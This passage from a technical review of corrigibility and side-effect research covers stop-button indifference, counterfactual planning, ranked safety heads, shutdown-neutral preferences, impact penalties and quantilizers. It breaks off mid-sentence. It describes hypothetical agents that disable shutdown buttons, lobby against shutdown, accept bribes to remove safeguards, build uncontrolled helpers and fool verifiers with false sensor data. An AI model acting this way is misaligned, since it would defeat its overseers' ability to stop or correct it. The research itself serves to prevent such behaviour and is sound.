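GRACE lets people read and contest the rules, which they can't do with a learned score. But the guard still has to decide whether a particular sentence counts as assessing the risk, and Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that matching specific actions to such categories isn't trivial. They illustrate the design with scenarios, mention two proof-of-concept implementations, and leave a fuller empirical evaluation to later work.

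### Editing the specification

A gate that checks plans against a specification gives engineers a place to add a safety term even if the agent proposing the plans has no explicit objective. They can edit the specification without changing the agent's weights. The edit changes which plans pass but not what the agent is trying to do. If they added a limit on side effects, the agent would look for the most rewarding plans within that limit.

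If the verifier checks every plan at run time, a new rule in the specification applies to the next plan. If the designers instead verified a policy once before deployment, the rule has no effect until they verify the policy again, and they may have to retrain it to make it pass. In either case, the specification can rule out every plan that blocks a fire door, but it can't make the agent propose a good alternative.

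A term in the specification has a clear meaning only if the world model represents it clearly. In a model that experts have audited, "distance to the nearest person" is a named variable, but in a black-box simulator a learned readout has to supply it, as in the JEPA planners. Whatever logic the specification uses, a term such as "harm" will probably depend on a trained classifier or on a language model's interpretation of a policy.

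The agent's learned parts can't override the specification if every action goes through the gate. This is an advantage over LeCun's design, where the configurator can set a guardrail's weight to zero. But the agent may be able to affect the world through channels that nobody thought of as actions, such as the text of a plan that a human operator reads. The gate also has learned parts of its own, and a harmful plan can pass if the world model fails to predict the harm or the classifier fails to recognise it.

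Designers can freeze the specification and the proof checker, which is small enough for people to inspect. They will often want to update the world model, and after each update they must recheck existing certificates, since a proof about the old model may not hold in the new one. To protect the gate against the agent, Dalrymple and colleagues point to proposals for hardware that reveals tampering and erases its secret keys in response. That protection would also have to cover the sensors, since a dangerous plan can pass the gate with a correct proof based on false readings.

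## Making an explicit objective accept shutdown and correction

A gate can reject a plan that blocks the stop button, but an agent that gains from staying switched on will keep proposing such plans. Since 2010, researchers have looked for ways to remove that incentive.

### What a press of the button costs

The warehouse robot delivers 10 crates in an undisturbed shift. Suppose there is a 30% chance that staff press the stop button after the fourth crate. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected total is 0.7 · 10 + 0.3 · 4 = 8.2 crates. Disabling the button first takes as long as delivering one crate, so the robot would then deliver 9. A planner that maximizes only the expected number of crates will therefore disable the button, even if it has no built-in drive for self-preservation.

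Soares and colleagues expect more of a corrigible agent than that it tolerates being switched off. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair a broken button or at least report it, and it should preserve their control when it builds new machines or rewrites itself. For the stop button, they turn this into five conditions on the utility function:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
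2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if those obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal task.

The designers could assign a value to stopping. If a stopped shift counts as c crates, leaving the button alone is worth 7 + 0.3c. When c is below 6.7, the robot still prefers to disable the button and collect 9. When c is above 11.4, it prefers to provoke a press, for example by blocking a doorway, even though this takes one crate off its total. Values in between work, but the range narrows toward exactly 10 as tampering loses the robot fewer crates, and it shifts whenever the robot expects a different number of crates. On a busy shift with 20 crates, a value of 10 is too low and the robot disables the button again.

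Soares and colleagues think that penalizing the agent for tampering, as a guardrail cost on the button would, is the wrong approach. The agent would still gain if nobody pressed the button, so it would have a reason to search for methods that the definition of tampering misses. They compare the penalty to a cooling element added to a toaster that burns the bread. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to search for such methods.

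### Compensating the robot for the lost shift

Armstrong proposed in 2010 to let the agent calculate the right value of stopping for itself. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the utility function is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does, with

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

U_N rewards the normal task, U_S rewards shutting down, and a is the action the agent takes before it learns whether anyone will press the button. The correction f(a) is the utility the agent could have expected without a press minus the utility it expects from shutting down. Suppose U_S gives the robot 4 points if it stops at once and 0 if it drives on. An undisturbed shift is worth 10, so f is 10 − 4 = 6, and a stopped shift is also worth 4 + 6 = 10. The robot still stops when someone presses the button, because driving on would be worth only 0 + 6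 = 6. On the busy shift, f rises to 16 without anyone adjusting it.

| The robot's option | Value without the correction | Value with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 8.2 | 10 |
| Disable the button, at the cost of one crate | 9 | 9 |
| Take a shortcut that happens to cut the button's cable | 11 | 11 |

The corrected robot no longer disables the button. Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this utility function won't give up any task value to make a press more or less likely. Until the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes the button will never be pressed.

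Armstrong points out that designers need access to the utility function for this, but they don't need to understand it. The correction works on an objective too complicated for anyone to follow, as long as the code can compute its expected value with and without a press. If the agent becomes certain that a press is coming, the formula divides zero by zero, because there are no unpressed futures left to average. Armstrong therefore preferred to connect the explosives in his example to a quantum measurement, which keeps both outcomes possible. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) later presented an indifferent agent that avoids manipulating the process by which it acquires its values, so the idea covers correction as well as shutdown.

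### What the corrected robot won't pay for

The robot takes the shortcut to get an extra crate, not to cut the button's cable. It places no value on a working button, so it has no reason to give up the crate. Soares and colleagues prove the general result that the agent accepts no loss on its task, however small, to remain stoppable. In their example, the agent writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If software that obeys the stop button takes slightly longer to write, the agent writes software that ignores the button. A severe penalty in U_S for runaway machinery doesn't help, because f(a) cancels it.

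The correction can even give the agent a reason to have itself switched off. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that just watches expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the average over unpressed futures would be 10, and the agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people switch it off.

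Soares and colleagues think reasoning about counterfactuals might fix the coin problem, but they are less hopeful about the shutdown machinery. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal task agent before the button is pressed won't devote any resources to its own shutdown, but one that devoted unlimited resources to it would waste them repeatedly checking the button. Nobody has settled what share of its resources an agent should devote to this.

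A world-model planner can implement the correction fairly directly. The corrected agent ranks plans by the futures in which the button is not pressed, so the planner's code can sample futures for each plan, discard those that contain a press and average the scores of the rest. The button's signal is digital and can enter the system as a separate input, which makes it easier to recognise than most things a guardrail has to detect. The critic would need the same correction, because it scores what happens beyond the planner's horizon.

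In a brain-like agent, the written code could respond to a button press by giving the agent whatever reward the critic was still forecasting. The press would then be neither better nor worse than expected, so the critic would not learn to rate it as bad. But presses are rare, so the agent's longer plans would depend on how the critic generalises from a few examples.

A specification doesn't rank acceptable outcomes, so an indifference term would do nothing in a verifier. But a verifier can supply what the term lacks by requiring that the button still work after every step. This rule would reject the cable shortcut. The toaster objection is weaker against the rule if the agent being checked is indifferent, because such an agent isn't searching for a way around it and the rule mainly has to catch accidents. The rule would not catch the small arm, which leaves the button working.

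### Holtman's factory and its second goal

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) tests an improved correction in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production. After that, it loses 2 points for each petrol car. If the agent doesn't interfere, people press the button at the end of the sixth time step. The agent can also give up one car in ten to lobby for an earlier or later press. It predicts its small world perfectly, so the simulation shows its incentives without distortion from learning errors.

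Without a correction, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. When each step of lobbying delayed the press by more than one step, the button was never pressed. With the correction, the agent did no lobbying. It built petrol cars for six steps and switched to electric cars after the button was pressed.

Holtman's agent calculates its compensation from the state of the world at the moment of the press. If the coin has already landed tails, the agent is compensated for a world with tails, so it gains nothing from the small arm. The cable problem remains. In one simulation, the agent could take an action that disabled the button and changed that step's output. It left the button alone when the action would lower output to 99% of normal, and disabled or pressed it when the action would raise output to 101%.

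One remedy is to make tampering harder. In Holtman's example, a remote centre keeps sending messages, signed with a secret key, that permit the agent to continue with its normal goal. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a press of the button. To disable such a button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, which would take far more effort than a detour around a cable.

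The other remedy adds a term to the objective. The corrected agent wouldn't give up even one car to protect equipment that it needed only after the button press. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation in which an agent with the post-press goal could no longer reach a minimum score. The agent then protected the equipment, and when it could build a second assembly line, it chose one that obeyed the stop signal. But the penalty covers only what the post-press goal measures, which is finished cars, so a subsidiary machine that makes petrol engines and ignores the button wouldn't trigger it. Holtman assumes that agents will usually want to keep control of the machines they build, and says further safety layers would be welcome. The assumption is plausible, but a machine under the agent's control could still ignore the button.

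The proof of corrigibility also requires that the agent can always keep its reward function intact, and that its surroundings don't react to which reward function is stored inside it. An outsider can break the first condition with a bribe. When a visitor offered the agent six petrol cars to delete the correction, the agent accepted.

### Planning in an edited world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, gets similar behaviour by editing the world model and leaving the reward function unchanged. The agent learns a model of the real world and uses it to construct a *planning world* that differs from reality in some chosen way. It finds the best action in the planning world and takes that action in the real one.

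Once someone presses the stop button, fixed code outside the planner replaces every action with doing nothing. The planning world doesn't include this code, so the robot plans as if it would keep carrying crates after a press. It expects 10 crates if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables the button. The small arm is useless here too, because a press in the planning world doesn't remove the futures in which the coin lands tails. The shortcut through the cable is still worth 11.

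The same method lets people correct the objective while the agent runs. Suppose they can enter a new reward function at a terminal. An ordinary planner that earns 10 points for making 10 paperclips could earn 10^10000 points by entering a different function, so it would fight people for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In Holtman's planning world, the current function scores every future step, whatever anyone enters later. Entering that different function would therefore gain the agent nothing, so it goes on making paperclips. When people enter a new function, the agent plans with it from the next step on.

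An agent that is indifferent to the terminal's signal might still destroy the terminal. If it makes paperclips, it might melt the terminal down for the metal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping cheaper metal closer by. The edit also leaves some motives to control the button. For example, the agent may predict that threatening people into helping it would work better if they couldn't reach the button. Holtman calls this an indirect incentive and relies on human oversight and other safety layers to deal with it.

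The edit can also make people in the agent's planning world behave strangely. In earlier simulations that Holtman describes, they physically attacked the agent because their terminal had no effect. An agent that predicts such an attack may prepare for it in the real world, even though the terminal works there and nobody plans to attack.

Counterfactual planning requires a learned world model, a separate reward function, a planner that uses both at run time, and stop code that the planner can't bypass. A design that includes the terminal must also keep the terminal's signal separate from the rest of the state. LeCun's design has most of these parts. If the agent has distilled its plans into a policy, the stop code still works on that policy, but a new reward function won't change what the policy does.

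The world model could restore the robot's reason to disable the stop button. In every recording of a real press, the robot stands still afterwards. A network trained on those recordings may predict that the robot stays still after a press whatever its planner commands. The button would then work in the planning world too, so disabling it would let the robot keep pursuing its objective there. Designers could avoid this by hiding the button's state from the network, or by training the network on simulated shifts in which the robot carries on after a press.

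Most of a brain-like agent's longer plans depend on its critic. If the critic learned from real experience, there is no planning world to edit, so the designers would have to train it on imagined episodes in which the button does nothing. A verifier could work alongside Holtman's planner, but it would have to check plans against a different model, one of the real world, where people can stop the robot. If it used the planning world, it might approve a plan that breaks the button, because the button does nothing there.

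### Nayebi's ranked heads

If an agent places no value on its shutdown button, its reasons to protect the button can only come from outside the agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) includes the button's value in the objective and ranks it above the task. The agent has five scores, which Nayebi calls heads. It multiplies each by a weight and maximises the sum, and the weights are far enough apart that a lower-ranked head can't outweigh a higher-ranked one. The weights below satisfy the conditions for a robot whose task score stays between −10 and 10.

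| Head | What it scores | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off | 400 |
| Switch access | 0, minus any change in the predicted chance that the off switch works | 300 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise | 200 |
| Caution | 0, minus a penalty of up to 1 for side effects | 100 |
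| Task | Usefulness, here in crates | 1 |

If the robot acts without approval, its deference score falls from +1 to −1, which lowers its total by 800 points. In Nayebi's accounting, it could recover at most 400 points through truthfulness, 100 through caution and 20 through the task. No number of crates can make up the difference, because the task score has a ceiling. If one crate could be worth a million points, the ranking would fail, as the guardrail penalty did on the busy shift.

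The first theorem concerns a single round of an off-switch game, in which the agent acts, switches itself off or waits for a human to approve. Every optimal agent in this game waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, causes as few side effects as it can, and only then pursues the task. Such an agent doesn't take the cable shortcut, because cutting the cable lowers the second head by up to 300 points and gains only one point. The game's rules assume that the agent obeys the human's answer, so the designers still have to build a switch that works.

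A second result allows for errors in the learned heads and in the planning. The probability of a failure is at most C(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model), where ε_ctrl is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one and ε_model is the largest error in the total score. With the example weights, C is about 0.02. Even with perfect planning, the total score must be within 0.13 points of its true value to guarantee a failure probability below 1%. The truthfulness head has a weight of 200, so its error could be no larger than about 0.0006. The abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires this accuracy in every possible situation. Training gives a low average error, but a planner's search tends to find the situations where the error is large.

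Nayebi extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves with the same five heads. The extension requires each safety margin to exceed 2 · B_max · γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is the largest score the five heads can give in one step and the discount factor γ is how much the next step counts relative to the present one. The margin for caution is always smaller than the caution weight, and the ranking makes B_max more than 4.5 times that weight, so γ must be below 0.1, or below 0.04 with the example weights. An agent with γ = 0.1 values a crate two steps ahead at a hundredth of a crate now, so it hardly plans. Holtman's factory agent used 0.9. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights for more patient agents, but this also raises B_max, and γ must still be below 0.1. A patient agent with these heads may still be corrigible, but the theorem doesn't cover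 it.

Nayebi also motivates the separate heads with an impossibility result. In some environments, an agent can shut down and receive zero reward from then on, rewire itself to receive more than twice the best genuine reward, or enter catastrophic states that its reward function mistakenly scores as good. No single reward function makes an agent meet all five conditions of Soares and colleagues in all such environments. This doesn't rule out every agent with a single reward. Nayebi's own agent adds its heads into one number, so it too maximises a single reward. It avoids the impossibility result because the largest weight rewards waiting for approval, and because the game for which Nayebi proves its safety doesn't include rewiring.

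If attackers might replace the heads, someone has to check the resulting agent. No program can decide for every possible agent whether it will ever misbehave. One could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if a given computer program halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can predict whether a program will halt. Nayebi shows that checks over a limited number of steps remain feasible, so a designer can at least certify the agent for that many steps ahead.

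LeCun's cost module already adds up weighted terms, so it could hold the five heads if the designers fix the weights and cap the task score. The deference head needs no learned part, because the code can check whether the agent asked for approval. The switch-access head has to forecast whether the switch will work, and the truthfulness head has to judge sentences. In a brain-like agent, the critic would merge all five heads into a single forecast, and an error of a few per cent in a total of several hundred points would be larger than the whole task score. A verifier could treat the top four heads as conditions that every plan must satisfy. It would then need neither weights nor a cap on the task score, but it would have to tolerate some side effects, since nearly every useful plan has a few.

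Even if every head worked perfectly, the robot would still ask for approval before each action, and a person who approves thousands of actions a day won't examine them closely. Nayebi's proof that people benefit overall assumes, among other things, that the overseer switches the robot off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown. The truthfulness head does not guarantee that the overseer can tell when an action is worse. It penalises false sentences, but a robot that says nothing, or mentions only the reassuring facts, still gets the maximum score.

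### Preferences only between shifts of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley would remove some of the agent's preferences instead of adding new ones. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind his argument that many agents will favour preventing shutdown. One is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with its shutdown button. A penalty for the tampering itself would make that assumption false. Thornley keeps the assumption and removes the agent's preference for a longer working life.

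In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) recommend training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Trained this way, the robot would prefer 10 crates to 8 in a full shift, and 5 crates to 4 in a shift that staff cut short. It would have no preference between 4 crates in a short shift and 10 in a full one.

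Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the robot were indifferent between those two shifts, adding a fifth crate to the short shift would make the robot prefer it, and the robot would try to get itself stopped early. A robot without a preference still has none after the extra crate. No utility function can represent this pattern, because it would assign each shift a number, and any two numbers can be compared. The objective module therefore has to keep a separate ranking for each shift length.

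The robot also needs a rule for choosing when it doesn't know how long the shift will last. A simple one gives each length l a fixed weight w_l and ignores how likely that length is:

score(a) = Σ w_l · E[crates | length l, a], summed over the lengths.

If short and full shifts each get a weight of one half, leaving the button alone scores ½ · 4 + ½ · 10 = 7. Disabling the button loses one crate at either length, so it scores ½ · 3 + ½ · 9 = 6. It also makes a short shift much less likely, but this doesn't affect the score, so the robot leaves the button alone. The indifferent robot of Soares and colleagues in effect puts all its weight on the full shift. Thornley's robot also tries to do well if someone stops it early, for example by delivering urgent crates first.

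To train such an agent, Thornley and colleagues use a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length. Suppose a robot does two shifts, earns 1 point for doing each as well as its length allows, and loses a tenth of a point if it picks the same length twice. If it can't remember its first choice and picks the short shift with probability p, it expects

2 − 0.1 · (p² + (1 − p)²) points,

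which is highest at p = ½. The reward therefore teaches it to work well at each length and to choose between lengths at random. In the first experiments, simple agents that moved around gridworlds, small maps made of squares, learned to do both.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested the reward on larger networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained agents with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. On a test set, these agents were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than agents trained on a conventional reward, where useful means pursuing the goal effectively at each length. The safety property did not reduce performance in these tests.

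Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then put the models in a situation unlike their training, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happens.

| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
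| Share of prompts on which this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first measure is the better guide to what the models would do, because language models usually pick their answers at random according to the probabilities. The trained Qwen would therefore still pay to influence shutdown in about three cases out of ten, although the second measure makes the training look almost completely successful. The result is encouraging because the models had not trained on such choices. But the models were small and chose between fixed options, so the result doesn't show how a more capable agent would behave if it had to find its own way to resist.

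These experiments changed trained policies and needed no objective module. A planner could apply the idea more directly. Its code would group the predicted futures by when shutdown happens, average the task score within each group, and add the averages with fixed weights. This requires a world model that predicts shutdown, and futures long enough to include it. A planner that looks only ten seconds ahead would depend on its critic to give separate estimates for futures of different lengths. In a brain-like agent, the shrinking reward could be one of the written drives, and the agent's plans would change as the critic learned from it. A verifier has no preferences to remove, but its specification could require that no plan make early shutdown less likely than it would be if the robot stayed parked.

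The robot still takes the shortcut through the cable if it brings an extra crate at either shift length, since that scores ½ · 5 + ½ · 11 = 8, as long as some chance of an early stop remains. The robot can also have a reason to use the small arm again. With a weight of 0.9 on full shifts, a robot that has itself stopped whenever the coin lands tails scores 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 0 = 9, while a robot that just watches scores 5. Equal weights remove the advantage in this example, but the designers would have to find the right weights for every gamble the robot might face.

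Thornley's proposal also covers only shutdown. Suppose staff want to change the robot's goal at noon and let it finish the shift. The robot can compare a full shift with the change to a full shift without it, and it prefers the one with more crates. It therefore has the usual reason to resist the change, so staff would have to switch it off before editing its objective.

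## Limiting side effects and the strength of optimisation

A robot that accepts shutdown can still do a lot of damage before anyone shuts it down. Its designers can prohibit each kind of damage they foresee, but they won't foresee every kind. Impact penalties and quantilizers are meant to limit the damage they miss. Impact penalties lower the agent's score when it changes its surroundings, and quantilizers search less hard for the best plan.

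### Comparing a plan with doing nothing

An impact penalty compares the state that the agent brings about with a *baseline*, usually the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

task reward − β · d(s; s′),

where s is the state after the action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β converts that distance into the units of the task. A robot that crosses a room should then go around a vase, since the detour costs little. A robot that makes an omelette should still break the eggs, since it can't earn the reward in any other way. A hard constraint against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette too.

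The obvious way to measure d is to ask how easily the agent could get from s back to s′. But after breaking one vase it can't get back at all, so breaking a hundred more adds nothing to the penalty. *Relative reachability* measures how much the agent has put out of reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 ), summed over all states x.

Here |S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, smaller the more steps it would need to get there, and 0 if it could never get there. Suppose a simple warehouse model has eight states, one for each arrangement of the pallets. A robot that does nothing can still reach all eight. If it pushes a pallet into a corner and can't pull it out again, it can reach only six. If we ignore the number of steps, d is 2/8, and with β = 10 the penalty for the push is 2.5 crates.

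*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. A later version, from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, scores an action a in state s as

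score(a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, summed over the n auxiliary goals.

R is now the task reward, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as it could.

Suppose a stack of boxes half blocks the short aisle, and the robot would knock it over on the way through.

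| Auxiliary goal | Attainable after doing nothing | Attainable after the short aisle | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack empty pallets | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Sweep the floor | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Collect loose boxes | 5 | 7 | 2 |

The average change in the three values is 2. With λ = 1.5 the penalty is 3, so the short aisle scores 10 − 3 = 7. The long aisle changes none of the values and scores 8, so the robot takes it, even though its code contains nothing about the stack of boxes. On the busy shift the short aisle scores 20 − 3 = 17, so the robot takes that one, as it did under the guardrail penalty.

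Both measures require a forecast of what follows if the agent acts and another of what follows if it doesn't. A planner already makes the first, and it can get the second by running the same world model with an action of zero. If the code penalises only the robot's next action, all the candidate plans can share that baseline forecast. The attainable values are harder to obtain. Each Qᵢ is the value the agent could attain if it switched to a different goal and pursued it well, so the designers have to train an extra critic for every auxiliary goal.

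### Gridworld experiments, 2018 and 2019

The early tests used gridworlds and are most useful for showing how a badly designed penalty goes wrong. Krakovna and colleagues scored the results from 0 (undesired behaviour) to 1 (desired behaviour).

In one world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either measure took the dish off the belt, because the diner eating it would be an irreversible change from that state. This behaviour, called *interference*, scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In another world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks in that baseline, so an intact vase counts as an impact. With a common form of relative reachability, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase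 back on the belt to break. This is called *offsetting*, and it also scored 0, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline fixes both problems. It is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. Relative reachability and attainable utility performed well with this baseline. They also did well in a world where the shortest path pushes a box into a corner. Agents with no penalty scored 0 there, as did agents penalised only for being unable to return to the baseline.

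Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five worlds. Every agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, except the one with no penalty and the one marked "no model".

| Agent | Keeps the crate out of the corner | Avoids bumping into a person | Leaves its off switch alone | Leaves the rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
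| The same, no model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The off-switch column shows why attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch can do more for almost every auxiliary goal than one that people have turned off, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't apply. The version of relative reachability tested here failed two tests because it counted only losses and used a baseline in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five with a better penalty and baseline.

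The failure without a model matters most for the question of architecture. The switch turns the agent off unless the agent disables it within two steps. If an auxiliary goal pays one point for every step the agent stays on, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step, disabling the switch now makes the goal worth 250. Waiting one step and then disabling it makes the goal worth 249, so a one-step comparison gives a difference of 1. The planner continues the forecast, with the agent still doing nothing, until the shutdown has happened, and so compares 250 with 0.

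The auxiliary goals in these worlds were 30 random reward functions, though five were enough in the crate world. Turner and colleagues suggest that random goals work because the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others. Spilled paint on a factory floor, for instance, hinders almost any task there.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test and concluded that both penalties needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns, which do not affect the reward. The side-effect score measures how much the green patterns differ at the end from what they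 would have become without the agent.

In their 2020 tests, Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal, which was to maximise the one number output by a small encoder. They trained the encoder on images from random exploration. The table compares agents trained with the penalty to agents trained on the task reward alone using PPO, a standard algorithm.

| Task | Side effects, relative to PPO | Reward, relative to PPO |
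|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

Using an arbitrary auxiliary goal, with no reference to green cells, protected many of them, often without reducing performance on the task. But the size of the effect varied a lot, and the researchers tested the agents on their training maps. A simple penalty for any difference from the starting state protected green cells better on the removal task, though it usually ruined performance when yellow cells kept appearing. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave poor results, which the researchers couldn't explain. When the weight was too large, the agent stopped moving.

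These agents were also trained policies, so the penalty shaped their training but they didn't compute it when they acted. The gridworld planners did compute it at run time, but with perfect models of worlds with a few dozen states. Neither set of results covers the case that matters for a modern planner, which is computing the penalty at run time from a learned, imperfect model of a large world.

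### Which failures a better world model would cure

A penalty that compares outcomes only one step after each action can miss delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline for the next action already includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues solve this by forecasting what happens with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards, and comparing the two forecasts at every later step. This works as far ahead as the world model can predict, so a better model extends the protection.

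Interference and offsetting come from the choice of baseline, so forecasting the wrong baseline perfectly doesn't prevent them. Even the stepwise baseline has a drawback. Suppose the robot opens the door of a cold store to carry a crate through. If it then does nothing, the stock spoils, so the penalty for opening the door is large. But closing the door also makes a large difference compared with doing nothing, so a penalty that counts both gains and losses penalises the robot a second time. This gives the robot a reason to leave the door open. If the designers count only losses, closing the door carries no penalty, but the robot may disable its off switch again.

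Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee over the seats adds no impact. A better world model would only predict the crash more accurately. Designers need a better default, such as following the road, and would have to choose one for each kind of task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a related reference point from a 2021 post by Kosoy, which is how well an agent would do if it always handed the decision to a human. Designers could use this as a baseline, but the world model would then have to predict what the human would decide.

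Delegation is the hardest failure to repair, because attainable utility measures only what the robot itself could still achieve. Suppose the robot can build a helper that delivers crates and has no penalty in its own code. If the helper obeyed the robot, it would make many of the robot's auxiliary goals easier to achieve, which would increase the penalty. If it ignored the robot and kept out of its way, the robot's own abilities would stay the same, and building the helper would incur almost no penalty. The robot therefore has an incentive to build the helper that is harder to control. A capable helper could even deliberately hold the robot's abilities steady while changing everything else. Even a perfect forecast of these effects would not solve the problem, because the fault lies in what the penalty measures. Designers could add auxiliary goals for other people, such as how well the staff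 can do their own work, but someone would then have to model the staff.

### Tests since 2025

Recent work still compares an action's effects with a baseline but has changed most other parts of the method. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the consequences of an action before taking it, compares them with the stepwise inaction baseline, and penalises only negative effects.

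Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. The main model gives each available action a usefulness score U. Other models, the overseers, give their own scores qᵢ, and ordinary code picks the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where a₀ is a safe baseline action. The overseers' scores replace the attainable values, so nobody has to train extra critics. The code also adjusts the weight after every step,

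new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α),

where the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate that the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a violation raises the weight by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so nine clean steps cancel one violation. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate can't exceed α, even if the situations are chosen by an adversary.

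They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can lie, steal and betray. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged one ethical dimension. In one game, the violation rate fell from 21.5% without a penalty to 10.9% with a target of 10%. The game reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, a drop within the spread between runs. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5, not far above the 35.0 the agent earned by always taking the safest option.

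This setup gives a language model a rudimentary objective module. Networks produce the scores, but a line of code combines them and chooses the action, so an engineer can edit the rule without retraining anything. The penalty now measures how differently the overseers rate two actions, rather than impact in the original sense. Because it uses absolute differences, it also penalises an action for being more honest than the baseline. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method requires a safe baseline action and isn't well suited to very rare catastrophes. The weight rises only after a violation, which is too late if the first violation is the catastrophe.

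Other researchers measure side effects in language-model agents without an impact penalty. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether an agent will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that its instructions never mention. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on such agents has tested for side effects but not tried to train them away. The paper compares ways of training on negative examples, and none of its agents learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. None of these works puts relative reachability or attainable utility into a planner like V-JEPA 2-AC.

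### Quantilizers

Another way to limit harm is to stop the agent from looking for the best plan. An agent that *satisfices* accepts any plan whose expected utility is above some threshold, such as eight crates. But nothing steers it towards a harmless plan among those above the threshold. It might build a machine that delivers as many crates as possible, since such a machine would certainly deliver at least eight.

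Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, turned satisficing into a more precise rule in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The designers choose a *base distribution*, a set of actions with probabilities that they trust, such as how likely a human operator is to take each one. A q-quantilizer sorts these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q. Within that fraction it keeps the operators' relative probabilities, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

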